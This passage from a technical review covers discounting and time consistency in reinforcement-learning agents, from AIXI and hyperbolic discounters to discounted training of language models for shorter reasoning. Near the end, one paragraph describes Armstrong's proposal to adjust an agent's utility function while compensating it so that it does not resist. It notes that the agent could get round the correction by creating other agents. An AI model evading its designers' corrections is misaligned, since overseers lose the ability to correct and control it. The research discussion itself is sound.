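Here Δ(k, k+1) is the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's weights at ages k and k+1, taken over the dates from k+1 onwards. T is a date chosen so that no policy can add more than ε to the expected return from T onwards, as weighted by the first vector. If the weights change only slightly from one age to the next, the regret is small, so rounding errors cannot cause a large loss through endless postponement.

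The formula works only if all the vectors are on a suitable scale, because rescaling a vector changes its differences from the others without changing any decision. If an agent with γ = 0.95 uses weights of γ raised to the power of the delay, its vectors differ from one age to the next. If the exponent is the date instead, the vectors are identical over the remaining dates, and the bound correctly gives zero regret.

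The bound also covers an exponential discounter that can look only a limited number of steps ahead. With γ = 0.95 and a lookahead of 100 steps, the regret is at most about 0.12, when returns can be as high as 20. The bound is much weaker with a lookahead of 20 steps, where the regret can be up to about 4.6 and the highest possible return within the lookahead is 12.8.

For the agent that postpones forever, consecutive vectors differ by 1 and the bound is 2. Its actual regret is only 2/3, because it first planned to take the 2/3 unit at the second step. But Lattimore and Hutter construct other environments in which the regret comes very close to the bound, so no generally valid bound of this form could be much tighter.

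### Discounting in universal agents

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to do well in any computable environment. It considers every such environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. No computer can run it exactly. To compare returns over an endless future, AIXI needs the total discounted reward to be finite. The forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* objects that this requirement may not reflect reality.

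*General Discounting Versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) allows almost any sequence of discount weights. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the paper assigns the weights to dates, and they add up to a finite total. The agent uses the same weights at every age, so the proportionality theorem guarantees that it is time consistent, even if its discounting is far from exponential.

An agent with a constant γ may explore too little, which is one reason to consider other weights. Learning about an unfamiliar option lowers reward now and raises it over a long future, most of which the agent heavily discounts. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an agent can keep losing reward at a steady rate because it stopped exploring too soon. Under power discounting, the effective horizon grows with the agent's age. With weights of 1/t², an agent of age 100 gives about half of its remaining weight to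 the next 100 steps, and an agent of age 1,000 gives about half to the next 1,000. Under certain conditions, the average loss per step from not knowing the environment then shrinks towards zero.

Hutter compares the average reward over an agent's life so far with its discounted future reward, scaled to be comparable. If both converge as the agent ages, they converge to the same limit. If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does, and the reverse holds if the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to age. Power discounting meets both conditions. In the long run, an agent that uses it is therefore judged by something close to the average reward that Naik and colleagues recommend for endless tasks, and its objective never changes.

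The choice of discounting also affects what a universal agent can achieve even in theory. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define strong and weak versions of the requirement that an agent eventually perform as well as possible in every environment. They prove that no agent satisfies the strong version. For some kinds of discounting, an agent can satisfy the weak version, but no computer could run such an agent.

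### A simulation of three kinds of discounting

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested how geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting affect an agent's behaviour in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*. Their agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so it had nothing to learn. At each step it could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000, which it received on its sixth consecutive step of work. Each run lasted 200 steps. The agent planned with a version of UCT, the tree-search method that Jiang and colleagues tested on RockSample. It looked 10 steps ahead with geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 with power discounting.

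After each step, Lamont and colleagues compared the agent's action with what it had planned one step earlier. They found no inconsistent actions with geometric or power discounting. With hyperbolic discounting, the agent was inconsistent at only one of the settings they tried, κ = 1.8 (κ is the impatience parameter written as k above). At that setting, the agent planned at every step to take 4 units now and start working on the next step. It never started, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. Theory predicts this endless postponement for some hyperbolic discounters.

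However, the settings at which Lamont and colleagues report changes in behaviour do not match the rewards they give. An exact planner would behave as follows:

| Discounting | Reported behaviour | Behaviour calculated from the stated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | takes the 4 units up to γ = 0.4, is erratic at 0.5, works for the 1,000 from 0.6 | works for the 1,000 above γ ≈ 0.36 |
| Hyperbolic | changes at κ = 1.8, where it postpones at every step | works for the 1,000 below κ ≈ 8.1 and postpones at every step above that |
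| Power, with weight t^(−1.01) | takes the 4 units for about 100 steps, then gradually changes to working for the 1,000 | works for the 1,000 from the first step |

In the geometric case, working means giving up six payments of 4 units for 1,000 units that arrive five steps after the first payment would have. It is better if

1000γ⁵ > 4(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵),

which is true above γ ≈ 0.36. At γ = 0.5, working is worth 31 and the six payments are worth 7.9. Lamont and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour at this setting to a small difference in value and an inexact search. The search may well be at fault, but working is worth about four times as much.

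With hyperbolic discounting at κ = 1.8, the agent should start immediately rather than take 4 units and start one step later. The reward of 1,000 is worth 100 if the agent starts now and 85 if it starts one step later, so waiting loses about 15 units to gain 4. The loss falls to 4 only at κ ≈ 8.1, far outside the tested range of 1.0 to 3.0. With power discounting, the 1,000 is worth 164 at the first step, while the six payments together are worth 9.7. Starting immediately is also better than starting one step later, so the agent has no reason to wait 100 steps.

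The two published versions of the paper also contradict each other on how κ affects the hyperbolic agent's choice. In the longer version, the agent takes the 4 units when κ is low and works for the 1,000 when κ is high. In the conference paper by Lamont and colleagues, it does the reverse, which is correct because a higher κ means steeper discounting.

Errors in the tree search, or program settings that differ from the printed ones, could explain some of these differences. Rerunning the public code with an exact planner would help find the cause. Until then, the simulation illustrates what postponement looks like, but its thresholds are not reliable, and it is not good evidence that a growing horizon caused the late change under power discounting.

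### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

People's choices between sums of money often seem inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter cite research in which many people preferred 50 dollars in three years and three weeks to 20 dollars in three years, but preferred 20 dollars now to 50 dollars in three weeks. Both answers describe what people want today, so they do not show what the same people will choose in three years.

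Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that researchers often confuse:

- Stationarity: at any one time, moving both payments further into the future by the same amount does not change which one a person prefers.
- Time invariance: a person's preference between payments at given delays is the same whenever they are asked.
- Time consistency: a person's preference between payments on two particular dates is the same whenever they are asked.

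Any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose an agent's preferences are time invariant and time consistent, and it would now wait three steps for 2 units instead of taking 1 unit immediately. Time invariance implies that it would make the same choice ten steps from now, and time consistency then implies that it already prefers 2 units in thirteen steps to 1 unit in ten. Delaying both rewards by ten steps therefore does not change its preference, as stationarity requires.

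The preferences about 20 and 50 dollars violate stationarity. They imply inconsistency only if people's preferences are also time invariant, which many studies assume. For example, an agent with weights of 1/t² violates both stationarity and time invariance but is still consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. A person who violates stationarity may still agree with their future self about what should happen on a particular day.

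Halevy tested all three properties by asking first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between earlier and later payments on two occasions. In the first week, the students completed two lists of choices. One offered 100 dollars immediately or a sum between 99 and 110 dollars a week later, and the other offered 100 dollars in four weeks or a similar range of sums in five weeks. Four weeks later, they completed another list, choosing between 100 dollars immediately and a sum a week later. For each list, Halevy recorded the smallest later payment for which a student was willing to wait. Equal amounts on the two first-week lists indicate stationarity. Equal amounts on the two lists with an immediate payment indicate time invariance. Equal amounts on the first-week list for payments in four and five weeks and on the list completed four weeks later indicate consistency.

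In the main experiment, a coin toss determined whether the earlier or later choice about weeks four and five counted. Students might therefore have given matching answers to reduce their risk. In a second experiment, with a five-week gap, Halevy did not tell the students in advance what the second session would involve, and used only their later choices to set that session's payment.

| Pattern of choices | Agent with the same pattern | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
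|---|---|---|---|
| All three properties | constant γ | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariant only | same hyperbolic function at every age | 12 | 6 |
| Stationary only | γ falls from 0.95 to 0.7 for the whole future | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistent only | weight of 1/t² for each date | 15 | 3 |
| None | hyperbolic function whose k changes with age | 24 | 16 |

The agents in the table only illustrate the patterns, and the students may not have discounted in the same way. In the main experiment, 48 per cent of the students were time consistent, compared with 42 per cent in the second experiment. Ignoring differences of one dollar raises these figures to 60 and 56 per cent.

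Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 25 had stationary preferences, so the first week's answers alone would not have revealed their inconsistency. Another 15 students violated stationarity but were consistent, so those answers alone could have made them look inconsistent. Only 3 of the 117 fitted the standard account of hyperbolic discounting, with time-invariant preferences and extra impatience for immediate payments. Drouhin also concludes, from theory, that showing someone is inconsistent requires asking them at different dates.

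A group can be inconsistent even if every member is consistent. Suppose two people with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.5 make the waiting choice together by averaging their discount weights. If the 1 unit is available now, the 2 units are worth only 0.98 to the pair, so they take the 1 unit. If the 1 unit is one step away, it is worth 0.73 and the 2 units are worth 0.88, so they plan to wait. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* points out that such a group can be consistent if it gives up time invariance. The pair could average their weights for each date once, at the start, and keep those averages. Their joint choices would then become more patient over time, because the impatient member's weights shrink much faster.

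Halevy's results do not show that every inconsistent student had changed how they valued the future, because a student who is short of cash in week four may want 100 dollars immediately for that reason alone. In the main experiment, 25 students always chose the immediate 100 dollars in at least one of the two sessions, and only 4 of them had time-invariant preferences. Excluding these 25 students raises the share with consistent choices from 48 to 55 per cent. Money may have become more valuable to at least some of the inconsistent students by the second session, which would be a change in their rewards rather than in their discounting.

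## Choosing how to describe an agent whose plans are inconsistent over time

An agent whose plans are inconsistent over time ranks the same outcomes differently at different dates. Deciding whether its objective has changed therefore requires choosing which ranking to treat as its objective. That choice depends partly on how the agent handles the conflict between its rankings.

### Resolute, naive and sophisticated agents

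Skalse and Abate illustrate the possibilities with an agent that gives the weight 1/(1 + t) to a reward t steps away. It can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. If it buys the membership, it can exercise at the next step, for a reward of −16, or go home. Exercising brings a reward of 30 one step later. At the start, the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

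which is better than going home. Once the agent has paid the fee, it discounts from the new date, and the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is now better.

Skalse and Abate define three ways to act on such preferences:

- A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. It buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent works out the best plan again at every step and takes the first action of that plan, without foreseeing that it will replan. It buys the membership and then goes home.
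- A sophisticated agent takes only actions that are best given what it will actually do later. It foresees that it would not exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership.

The resolute agent gets 1, the naive agent −1 and the sophisticated agent 0, judged by the weights at the start. All three have the same rewards and discount function, so an observer who wants to infer the rewards must also assume which type the agent is. With exponential discounting, the distinction disappears because all three types follow an optimal policy.

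Skalse and Abate prove that, in tasks that always end, naive, sophisticated and resolute agents each have at least one deterministic policy. Naive and sophisticated agents can act on the present state alone. A resolute agent may also need to keep track of time, because its first plan can include different actions for the same state at different times.

An agent that foresees its own later choices can end up with less than one that does not. Suppose an agent gives full weight to an immediate reward and half weight to any later one. It can take one of four rewards: 4 units now, 6 at the next step, 9 at the one after, or 14 at the last. The naive agent passes up the 4 and then the 6, because half of 14 is 7, but then takes the 9. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 9 at the third step, so at the second step it would compare 6 with half of 9 and take the 6. Knowing this, it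 compares 4 with half of 6 at the first step and takes the 4. The resolute agent keeps to its original plan of waiting for the last reward and gets 14.

### One changing objective or a series of fixed ones

One way to describe a time-inconsistent agent is as a single agent whose objective changes as time passes. This fits the ordinary idea that a program or person with one continuous memory is one agent. But it implies that the objective of nearly every hyperbolic discounter changes all the time, so "the objective has changed" no longer distinguishes an agent that a designer has edited from one that has only grown older.

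An observer can treat the agent's ranking of policies at one date as its objective. For a resolute agent, the natural date is the start. Its objective is then unchanged if its rewards are the same and its first discount vector is the same up to scale. Fixing the date gives a single standard for ranking policies, and ordinary optimisation methods can be adapted to it.

Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, does this for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives an immediate reward the weight 1 and a reward t steps away the weight σγᵗ. The factor σ, between 0 and 1, lowers the weight of every later reward. After the first step, the weights σγ, σγ², σγ³, ... are proportional to those of an exponential discounter. Eshwar proves that the best plan is a separately chosen first step followed by the ordinary optimal policy for γ, and gives a learning algorithm that provably finds this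 plan.

With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, waiting for the 2 units is worth 0.86 when the 1 unit is available immediately. A resolute agent takes the 1 unit if it faces this choice at its first step, but waits if it faces the choice at any later step. From the second step on, it behaves like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.95, so an observer who sees only those steps cannot infer σ.

The weakness of this standard is that there may be few resolute agents. The first ranking is a poor guide to the later behaviour of an agent that replans. The starting point can also be arbitrary. Restarting a program halfway through a task may change its first ranking even though the program is the same.

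The other description treats the agent as a series of agents, one for each moment. Each has its own fixed objective and controls only the action at its own moment. *Variance strikes back* (2025) traces the idea to Strotz, who advised choosing "the best plan among those that (they) will actually follow". Robert Pollak, and later Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, turned it into a game among an agent's successive selves. In continuous time, a self that acts for only an instant would have no effect, so researchers let each self control a short interval, as Possamaï (2026) explains in *Here, there and everywhere*.

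On this description, two versions of an agent have the same objective if their selves have the same objective at each age. Raising a hyperbolic discounter's k from 0.2 to 1 changes the objective at every age, but ageing alone does not count as a change. This works well for comparing two versions of a program. But a self that makes one decision and then disappears is an odd kind of agent, and what the selves do together depends on what each expects of the later ones as well as on their objectives. If the naive agent in the gym example learns to predict its own choices, it stops buying the membership. Learning this changes the agent's beliefs about itself but not any self's rewards or weights.

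For some purposes, an observer may prefer to describe an inconsistent agent as if it were consistent. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) used small simulated environments in which an AI system nudged hyperbolic discounters towards distant goals such as completing physical therapy. When the system had to learn how the environment worked, it did better if it modelled these people as exponential discounters with a suitably cautious γ, even when it could have used their true hyperbolic parameter k. A γ chosen because it leads to useful interventions does not measure what the person wants.

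### Equilibrium policies

Lattimore and Hutter work out what a sophisticated agent will do by treating its selves at different dates as players in a game. Each player chooses the action for its date and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own discount vector. A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, in every situation, including those the policy never reaches, no player could do better by changing only its own action.

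In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first player gives dates 1, 2 and 3 the weights 2, 1 and 2. The second gives dates 2 and 3 the weights 3 and 1. The first player can take 4 units immediately and end the game, or take 1 unit and let the second player choose between two continuations:

| Rewards at dates 1, 2 and 3 | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
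| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first player likes the last sequence best, but the second player would choose the middle one, so the first player takes the 4 units. A naive agent would continue, expecting 9 units, but would get only 5.

If the second player instead had weights 1 and 2, in proportion to the first player's, it would choose the last sequence, and the first player would continue. The first action would then change even though the first player's rewards and weights had not. A change in how an agent will discount later can therefore change what it does now, and an observer who saw only the first action might wrongly conclude that the agent's present objective had changed.

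Removing the temptation has a similar effect. If the 3 units at date 2 become 1 unit, the second player chooses the last sequence, so the first player again goes on. The agent prefers 4, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 3 when the tempting option exists, and the reverse when it does not. An agent that maximises one fixed weighted sum of rewards could do this only in a tie. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to prove that some equilibrium policies are not optimal for any single discount vector.

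Gan and colleagues give an example in which the first player has γ = 0.1 and all later players have γ = 0.8. An agent that always used 0.1 would stay where it is, and one that always used 0.8 would move to a second state. In the equilibrium, the first player instead takes 4 units immediately and moves to a third state that gives 3 units per step, because it knows that if it stayed, the next player would leave for the second state, at a reward of 0.

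Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions. They cut off rewards after some date, which makes the game finite, and solve it by working backwards from the end. As they move the cut-off date further away, some of the resulting policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game.

There can be more than one equilibrium. The agent that counts only the current step and the next, and so postpones a growing reward forever if it is naive, has two. The player at each step should wait if the next player will take its reward, and otherwise take its own. The agent gets 1/2 unit in the equilibrium where the players at odd steps take the reward, and 2/3 in the one where the players at even steps do. Both are better than the naive agent's endless postponement. But two agents with identical rewards, weights and foresight can behave differently, so a difference in behaviour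 between sophisticated agents does not prove a difference in objective. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's proof does not show how to calculate an equilibrium. Gan and colleagues give a method for agents whose γ varies with age and converges to a limit. The set of optimal policies changes at only finitely many values of γ. If the limit is not one of these values, the same policies are optimal for every player after some date T. The method assigns one of these policies to all those players, then works backwards from T to the first step.

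Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. With a constant γ, known methods find an optimal policy in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. The hardness result holds even if γ changes only once, dropping to 0 after date T. A date of one million takes seven digits to write down, but the calculation may have to work back through a million steps. Gan and colleagues therefore also look for approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating. These exist whenever γ approaches a limit, and an algorithm can find them by treating γ as constant once it has nearly stopped changing.

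Learning an equilibrium by trial and error is harder still. Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, study an example with two states. In the second state, the agent receives 17 units and returns to the first. In the first state, it can go straight to the second for no reward, or take 2 units and have only a 50 per cent chance of moving. With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the better action in the first state depends on what the later selves do there:

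| What later selves do | Value of going straight | Value of taking the 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| always go straight | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| always take the 2 units | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| toss a fair coin | 18.0 | 18.0 |

A naive agent takes the 2 units every time, expecting to go straight afterwards, and ends up with 16.7 instead of 19. Neither always taking the 2 units nor always going straight is an equilibrium, because the present self would do better by breaking either rule. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium, since both actions are then worth the same. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, there is also an equilibrium without random choices, but its actions must depend on the date or past events as well as the state.

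Eshwar and colleagues present the first algorithm that learns such equilibria without a model of the environment, and they show that it finds several in a small stock-keeping problem. They prove that if the algorithm settles on a policy, that policy is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it will settle on one.

More recent work studies policy iteration, in which a program assumes a policy for the later selves, calculates the present self's best response, assigns that response to all the selves and repeats. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) shows that this leads to an equilibrium in continuous-time problems with a fixed end date. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that in problems with no end date, policy iteration converges quickly if the agent discounts the future heavily enough. Both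 papers add a small bonus for acting randomly.

Cao and Wang also give an example in which the method fails. An agent loses 2 units at every step until it leaves. At each step it chooses a probability p of leaving and loses 4p units for that choice. Its discount function is the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.01ᵗ, which is almost the same as quasi-hyperbolic discounting with σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. If the present self expects the later selves to stay, the future is worth about −51, so leaving now is worthwhile. If it expects them to leave at once, the future is worth only about −3, so it prefers to stay and let them take the loss from leaving. Policy iteration alternates between these two answers forever. In the only equilibrium, the average probability of leaving at each step is just under one half.

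### Paying to bind a later self

A sophisticated agent may be willing to give up some reward to guarantee that it will carry out its present plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first player values the best sequence at 9 and the one it settles for at 8. It gives immediate rewards a weight of 2, so it would give up as much as half a unit of immediate reward to bind the second player. The sophisticated agent in the gym example would pay up to 1 unit on top of the fee for a contract that forced it to exercise. Eshwar mentions deadlines and savings plans as commitment devices that people use.

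In the waiting choice, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, five steps away from the 1 unit, will sacrifice up to about 0.056 units to make sure it waits. A naive agent will sacrifice nothing because it already expects to wait, and a resolute agent doesn't need to sacrifice anything. When the 1 unit becomes available, the bound agent would sacrifice up to 0.5 units to escape the commitment, so the commitment holds only if escaping requires a larger sacrifice than that.

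A bound agent behaves like a resolute one, but the weights of its later selves have not changed. If the agent binds itself by rewriting its own program to keep its present weights for all later dates, its later selves do get new objectives. The agent has preserved its objective if we judge by its first ranking, but it has changed every later objective if we compare selves of the same age.

### Aims with different discount factors

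An agent can be inconsistent even if everything it cares about has a constant discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5, with γ = 0.5, and work gives 0.3, with γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted sums:

| Plan | Value |
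|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. The next day, a naive agent adds up the values in the same way and again finds that playing for one day is best. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

The inconsistency comes from resetting the weights. When the agent first made its plan, it gave tomorrow's play a weight of 0.5 and tomorrow's work a weight of 0.9. When tomorrow arrives, it gives both a weight of 1, which raises the weight of play relative to work. If it kept the original weights, working from then on would be worth 2.70 and playing for one more day 2.68, so it would work as planned.

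Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such aims avoids the problem. The proof assumes that the aims and their combination satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory and are consistent over time. It also assumes that the combined agent is indifferent between two options if they are equally good under every aim, that each aim has some influence, and that the method works for any set of aims. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation.

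If two options are equally good for play but not for work, the combined agent's preference between them depends only on work. Putting the same step in front of both options multiplies the difference in their work value by 0.9, so the combined agent must discount that step by 0.9. If the options are instead equally good for work but not for play, the same argument shows that it must discount the step by 0.5. It cannot do both, so a combination that meets all the conditions is possible only if the aims share a discount factor.

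The solution is to let the weights depend on the agent's history. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's discount factor, which requires storing only one extra number per aim. In the example, the weight of play relative to work is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 at every step, so the agent plays once and then works forever. The reward for playing therefore depends on the history as well as on the current state and action. Although the weights change at every step, the ranking of the remaining plans stays the same.

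Pitis is not satisfied with this solution as a general rule because the preferences of the first moment then govern all later ones, which is undesirable if people's preferences change or if an AI system serves several generations. Pitis therefore suggests "historical discounting", in which the agent mixes the weights it has carried over with fresh ones at each step. In a test, the agent's taste gradually shifted over ten steps from constant play to occasional play. With only fresh weights, it played for five steps and then every ten steps, which was worth 2.635 by its first preferences. With 95 per cent of the weight on the carried-over values, the agent was still not strictly consistent, but it played once, worked for 23 steps and then played every ten steps, which was worth 3.163 by the same measure, close to the maximum of 3.200.

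### Freezing, balancing or adjusting the weights

Stuart Armstrong's *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (2017) applies the same structure to people. A person discounts long-term rewards by a factor close to 1 and short-term rewards, such as food or drugs, by a lower factor, and resets both discounts at every moment. Someone could turn this person's preferences into one consistent objective in three ways.

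Freezing the weights at their present values keeps today's ranking. But if the discount factor is 0.95 for long-term rewards and 0.7 for short-term ones, the relative weight of short-term rewards falls to about 5 per cent after ten steps, so the person practically gives up short-term pleasures. Balancing the rewards means using one discount factor for both. If that factor is 0.95, a short-term reward ten steps away has a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.03, so such rewards play a much larger part in long-term plans. Armstrong's third option is to design a new reward function, based on how the person typically lives, that leads to roughly the same mix of long-term and short-term rewards but more efficiently.

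Each option preserves the objective in a different sense. Freezing preserves the ranking of plans at one date, balancing preserves the rewards at each step, and the third option preserves typical behaviour. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent that designs a successor will normally want it to pursue the agent's current objective. But the argument applies equally at every date, and freezing the weights tomorrow would give a different objective from freezing them today.

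Armstrong has also proposed deliberately changing an agent's objective continually. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an agent that discounts by 10 per cent a year from a fixed starting date. After 70 years, the present has only about 0.1 per cent of the weight of the first year. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible, its best course may be to look for a way back. This behaviour is consistent over time, since the agent would always have wanted its later self to do so. Armstrong suggests that designers regularly replace the agent's utility function with one that gives the past little or no weight, and compensate the agent for any loss so that it has no reason to resist.

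The adjustment does not change the relative weights of all future dates. An agent that cannot affect the past therefore ranks its remaining plans as before, and by that standard its objective is the same. The adjustment does change what the agent should do if it can affect the past. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent could still get around the correction by creating other agents to research time travel and return to the present with extra resources. Limiting how much utility the agent can gain at any one time would reduce this risk.

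## What happens when only the discount factor or horizon is changed in training

A designer can retrain an agent with a new discount factor γ or planning horizon without changing the reward for any outcome. Most recent experiments of this kind use language models, which developers normally train without discounting.

### Discounting in language-model training

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is a step and each response is a complete run. The model usually gets a single reward at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because every response ends, developers can set the discount factor γ to 1. Nearly all training programs do so, and researchers rarely try other values, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026).

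If γ is below 1, a correct answer loses value with every token that comes before it, so training favours shorter responses. Values of γ that are mild in other settings are extreme here. A correct answer after 1,000 tokens keeps 90 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9999, 37 per cent at 0.999 and only 0.004 per cent at 0.99.

A language model can face a similar choice about waiting. Suppose it can guess immediately and be right half the time, or write three more tokens and be right for certain. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected discounted rewards are 0.5 and γ³, so the model should keep writing only if γ is above 0.794, the same threshold as before. If it needs 300 more tokens instead of three, the threshold rises to 0.998.

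### A reward for correct answers, discounted by length

Long responses are slow and expensive, which is the main reason to try a lower γ. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with the reward

R = γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a formatting reward,

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. The tokens of the final answer do not count towards K. When Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on one test fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

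They expected accuracy to survive mild discounting because of how the return behaves when γ is close to 1. Let ε = 1 − γ, let p be the probability that a policy gives a correct answer, and let L be the average number of steps before the reward in its successful responses. The discounted return is then approximately

p(1 − εL).

For two policies, the difference in return is approximately

p₁ − p₂ − ε(p₁L₁ − p₂L₂).

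If one policy is more accurate, p₁ − p₂ outweighs the rest once ε is small enough. If both are equally accurate, p₁ − p₂ is zero and the policy with the shorter successful responses is better. A Blackwell-optimal policy in this setting therefore maximizes accuracy first and then minimizes the length of successful responses.

How small ε must be depends on how close the policies are. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90 per cent of the time after 200 tokens, and another answers correctly 88 per cent of the time after 100. The more accurate policy has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.9998. At γ = 0.999, the less accurate policy has a higher return, 0.80 compared with 0.74.

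The approximation also requires a γ very near 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that its error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)ε², where H is the maximum number of steps. They set a limit of 786 tokens in one of their tests. With that limit, the bound is 0.003 at γ = 0.9999 but 0.31 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to guarantee anything about accuracy.

The training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the responses are correct, their undiscounted scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With γ = 0.999, a correct response with 150 reasoning tokens scores 0.86 and one with 250 scores 0.78, so the shorter one becomes more likely.

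The standard version of GRPO, which Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues analyse in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. This magnifies small differences, so when every answer in a group is right, the pressure to be brief is about as strong at γ = 0.9999 as at 0.999. Raising γ towards 1 matters mainly in groups that mix right and wrong answers, where it keeps the scores of long correct answers well above those of wrong ones.

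Ayoub and colleagues compared discounted and undiscounted training on several models. In the table, GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and the other tests contain competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 (%) | Accuracy at γ < 1 (%) | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens at γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 217.6 | 170.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125.4 | 108.7 |
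| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491.3 | 385.0 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these cases, and accuracy changed little except on AIME 2025. That test has only 30 problems, and Phi-4 attempted each one five times, so the apparent improvement is from 21 to 29 correct answers out of 150.

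Accuracy held up partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. For each model, they considered only the discounted runs that matched or beat the undiscounted run's training accuracy, and picked the one with the shortest responses. The results therefore show that some γ below 1 saves tokens with little loss of accuracy, but not that every γ near 1 does. In some comparisons they also changed how many responses the models generated per question, so that both runs processed similar amounts of text. This made the comparison fairer, but γ was then not the only difference between the runs.

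Ayoub and colleagues tried a range of values for the discount factor γ on a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B. Lowering γ reliably shortened the model's responses, but low enough values also reduced its accuracy.

If training always found the best policy, discounting could not raise accuracy on the training questions, because the undiscounted return is accuracy. Any gain must come from better learning or better performance on new questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think such gains are possible. Across three models and several ways of controlling length, accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. A discount factor that prevents needless reasoning could therefore help even when accuracy is the only goal, much as a low guidance discount factor can help an agent with limited data.

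### Whether discounting by length changes the objective

If having the same objective means having the same reward at each step, whether Ayoub and colleagues' models have the same objective depends on what counts as the reward. The checking program awards 1 for a correct answer in both kinds of training. But in the discounted run, the training program multiplies that number by γᴷ before the learning algorithm uses it, so the run can also be described as undiscounted training with a reward that shrinks as the response gets longer. The code thus implements the rewriting that Legg and Hutter proposed. When γ is near 1, this has almost the same effect as subtracting ε per token from the reward for each correct response.

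Lowering γ from 1 to slightly below 1 keeps only the quickest of the previously optimal policies, as in the earlier example of two policies that are always right. A model that fully achieves the new objective therefore also achieves the old one, but the reverse need not be true. If γ is too low, achieving the new objective no longer guarantees achieving the old one.

The policy ordering changes more easily, as with the two Qwen2.5 7B models that Ayoub and colleagues trained on MATH. The undiscounted model is slightly more accurate, so it ranks higher at γ = 1. If every correct response had its model's average length and all its tokens counted toward the discount, the discounted model would rank higher at any γ below about 0.99996.

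Ayoub and colleagues report the finished models' accuracy and length separately, rather than judging the models by discounted return. They choose γ to reduce length without losing accuracy, so brevity is part of their goal and the particular value of γ is a means to it. Someone who previously cared only about accuracy would change their goal by adopting this one, but would not change it again by replacing γ = 0.9998 with 0.9999 to get a better balance.

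### Discounting each token separately

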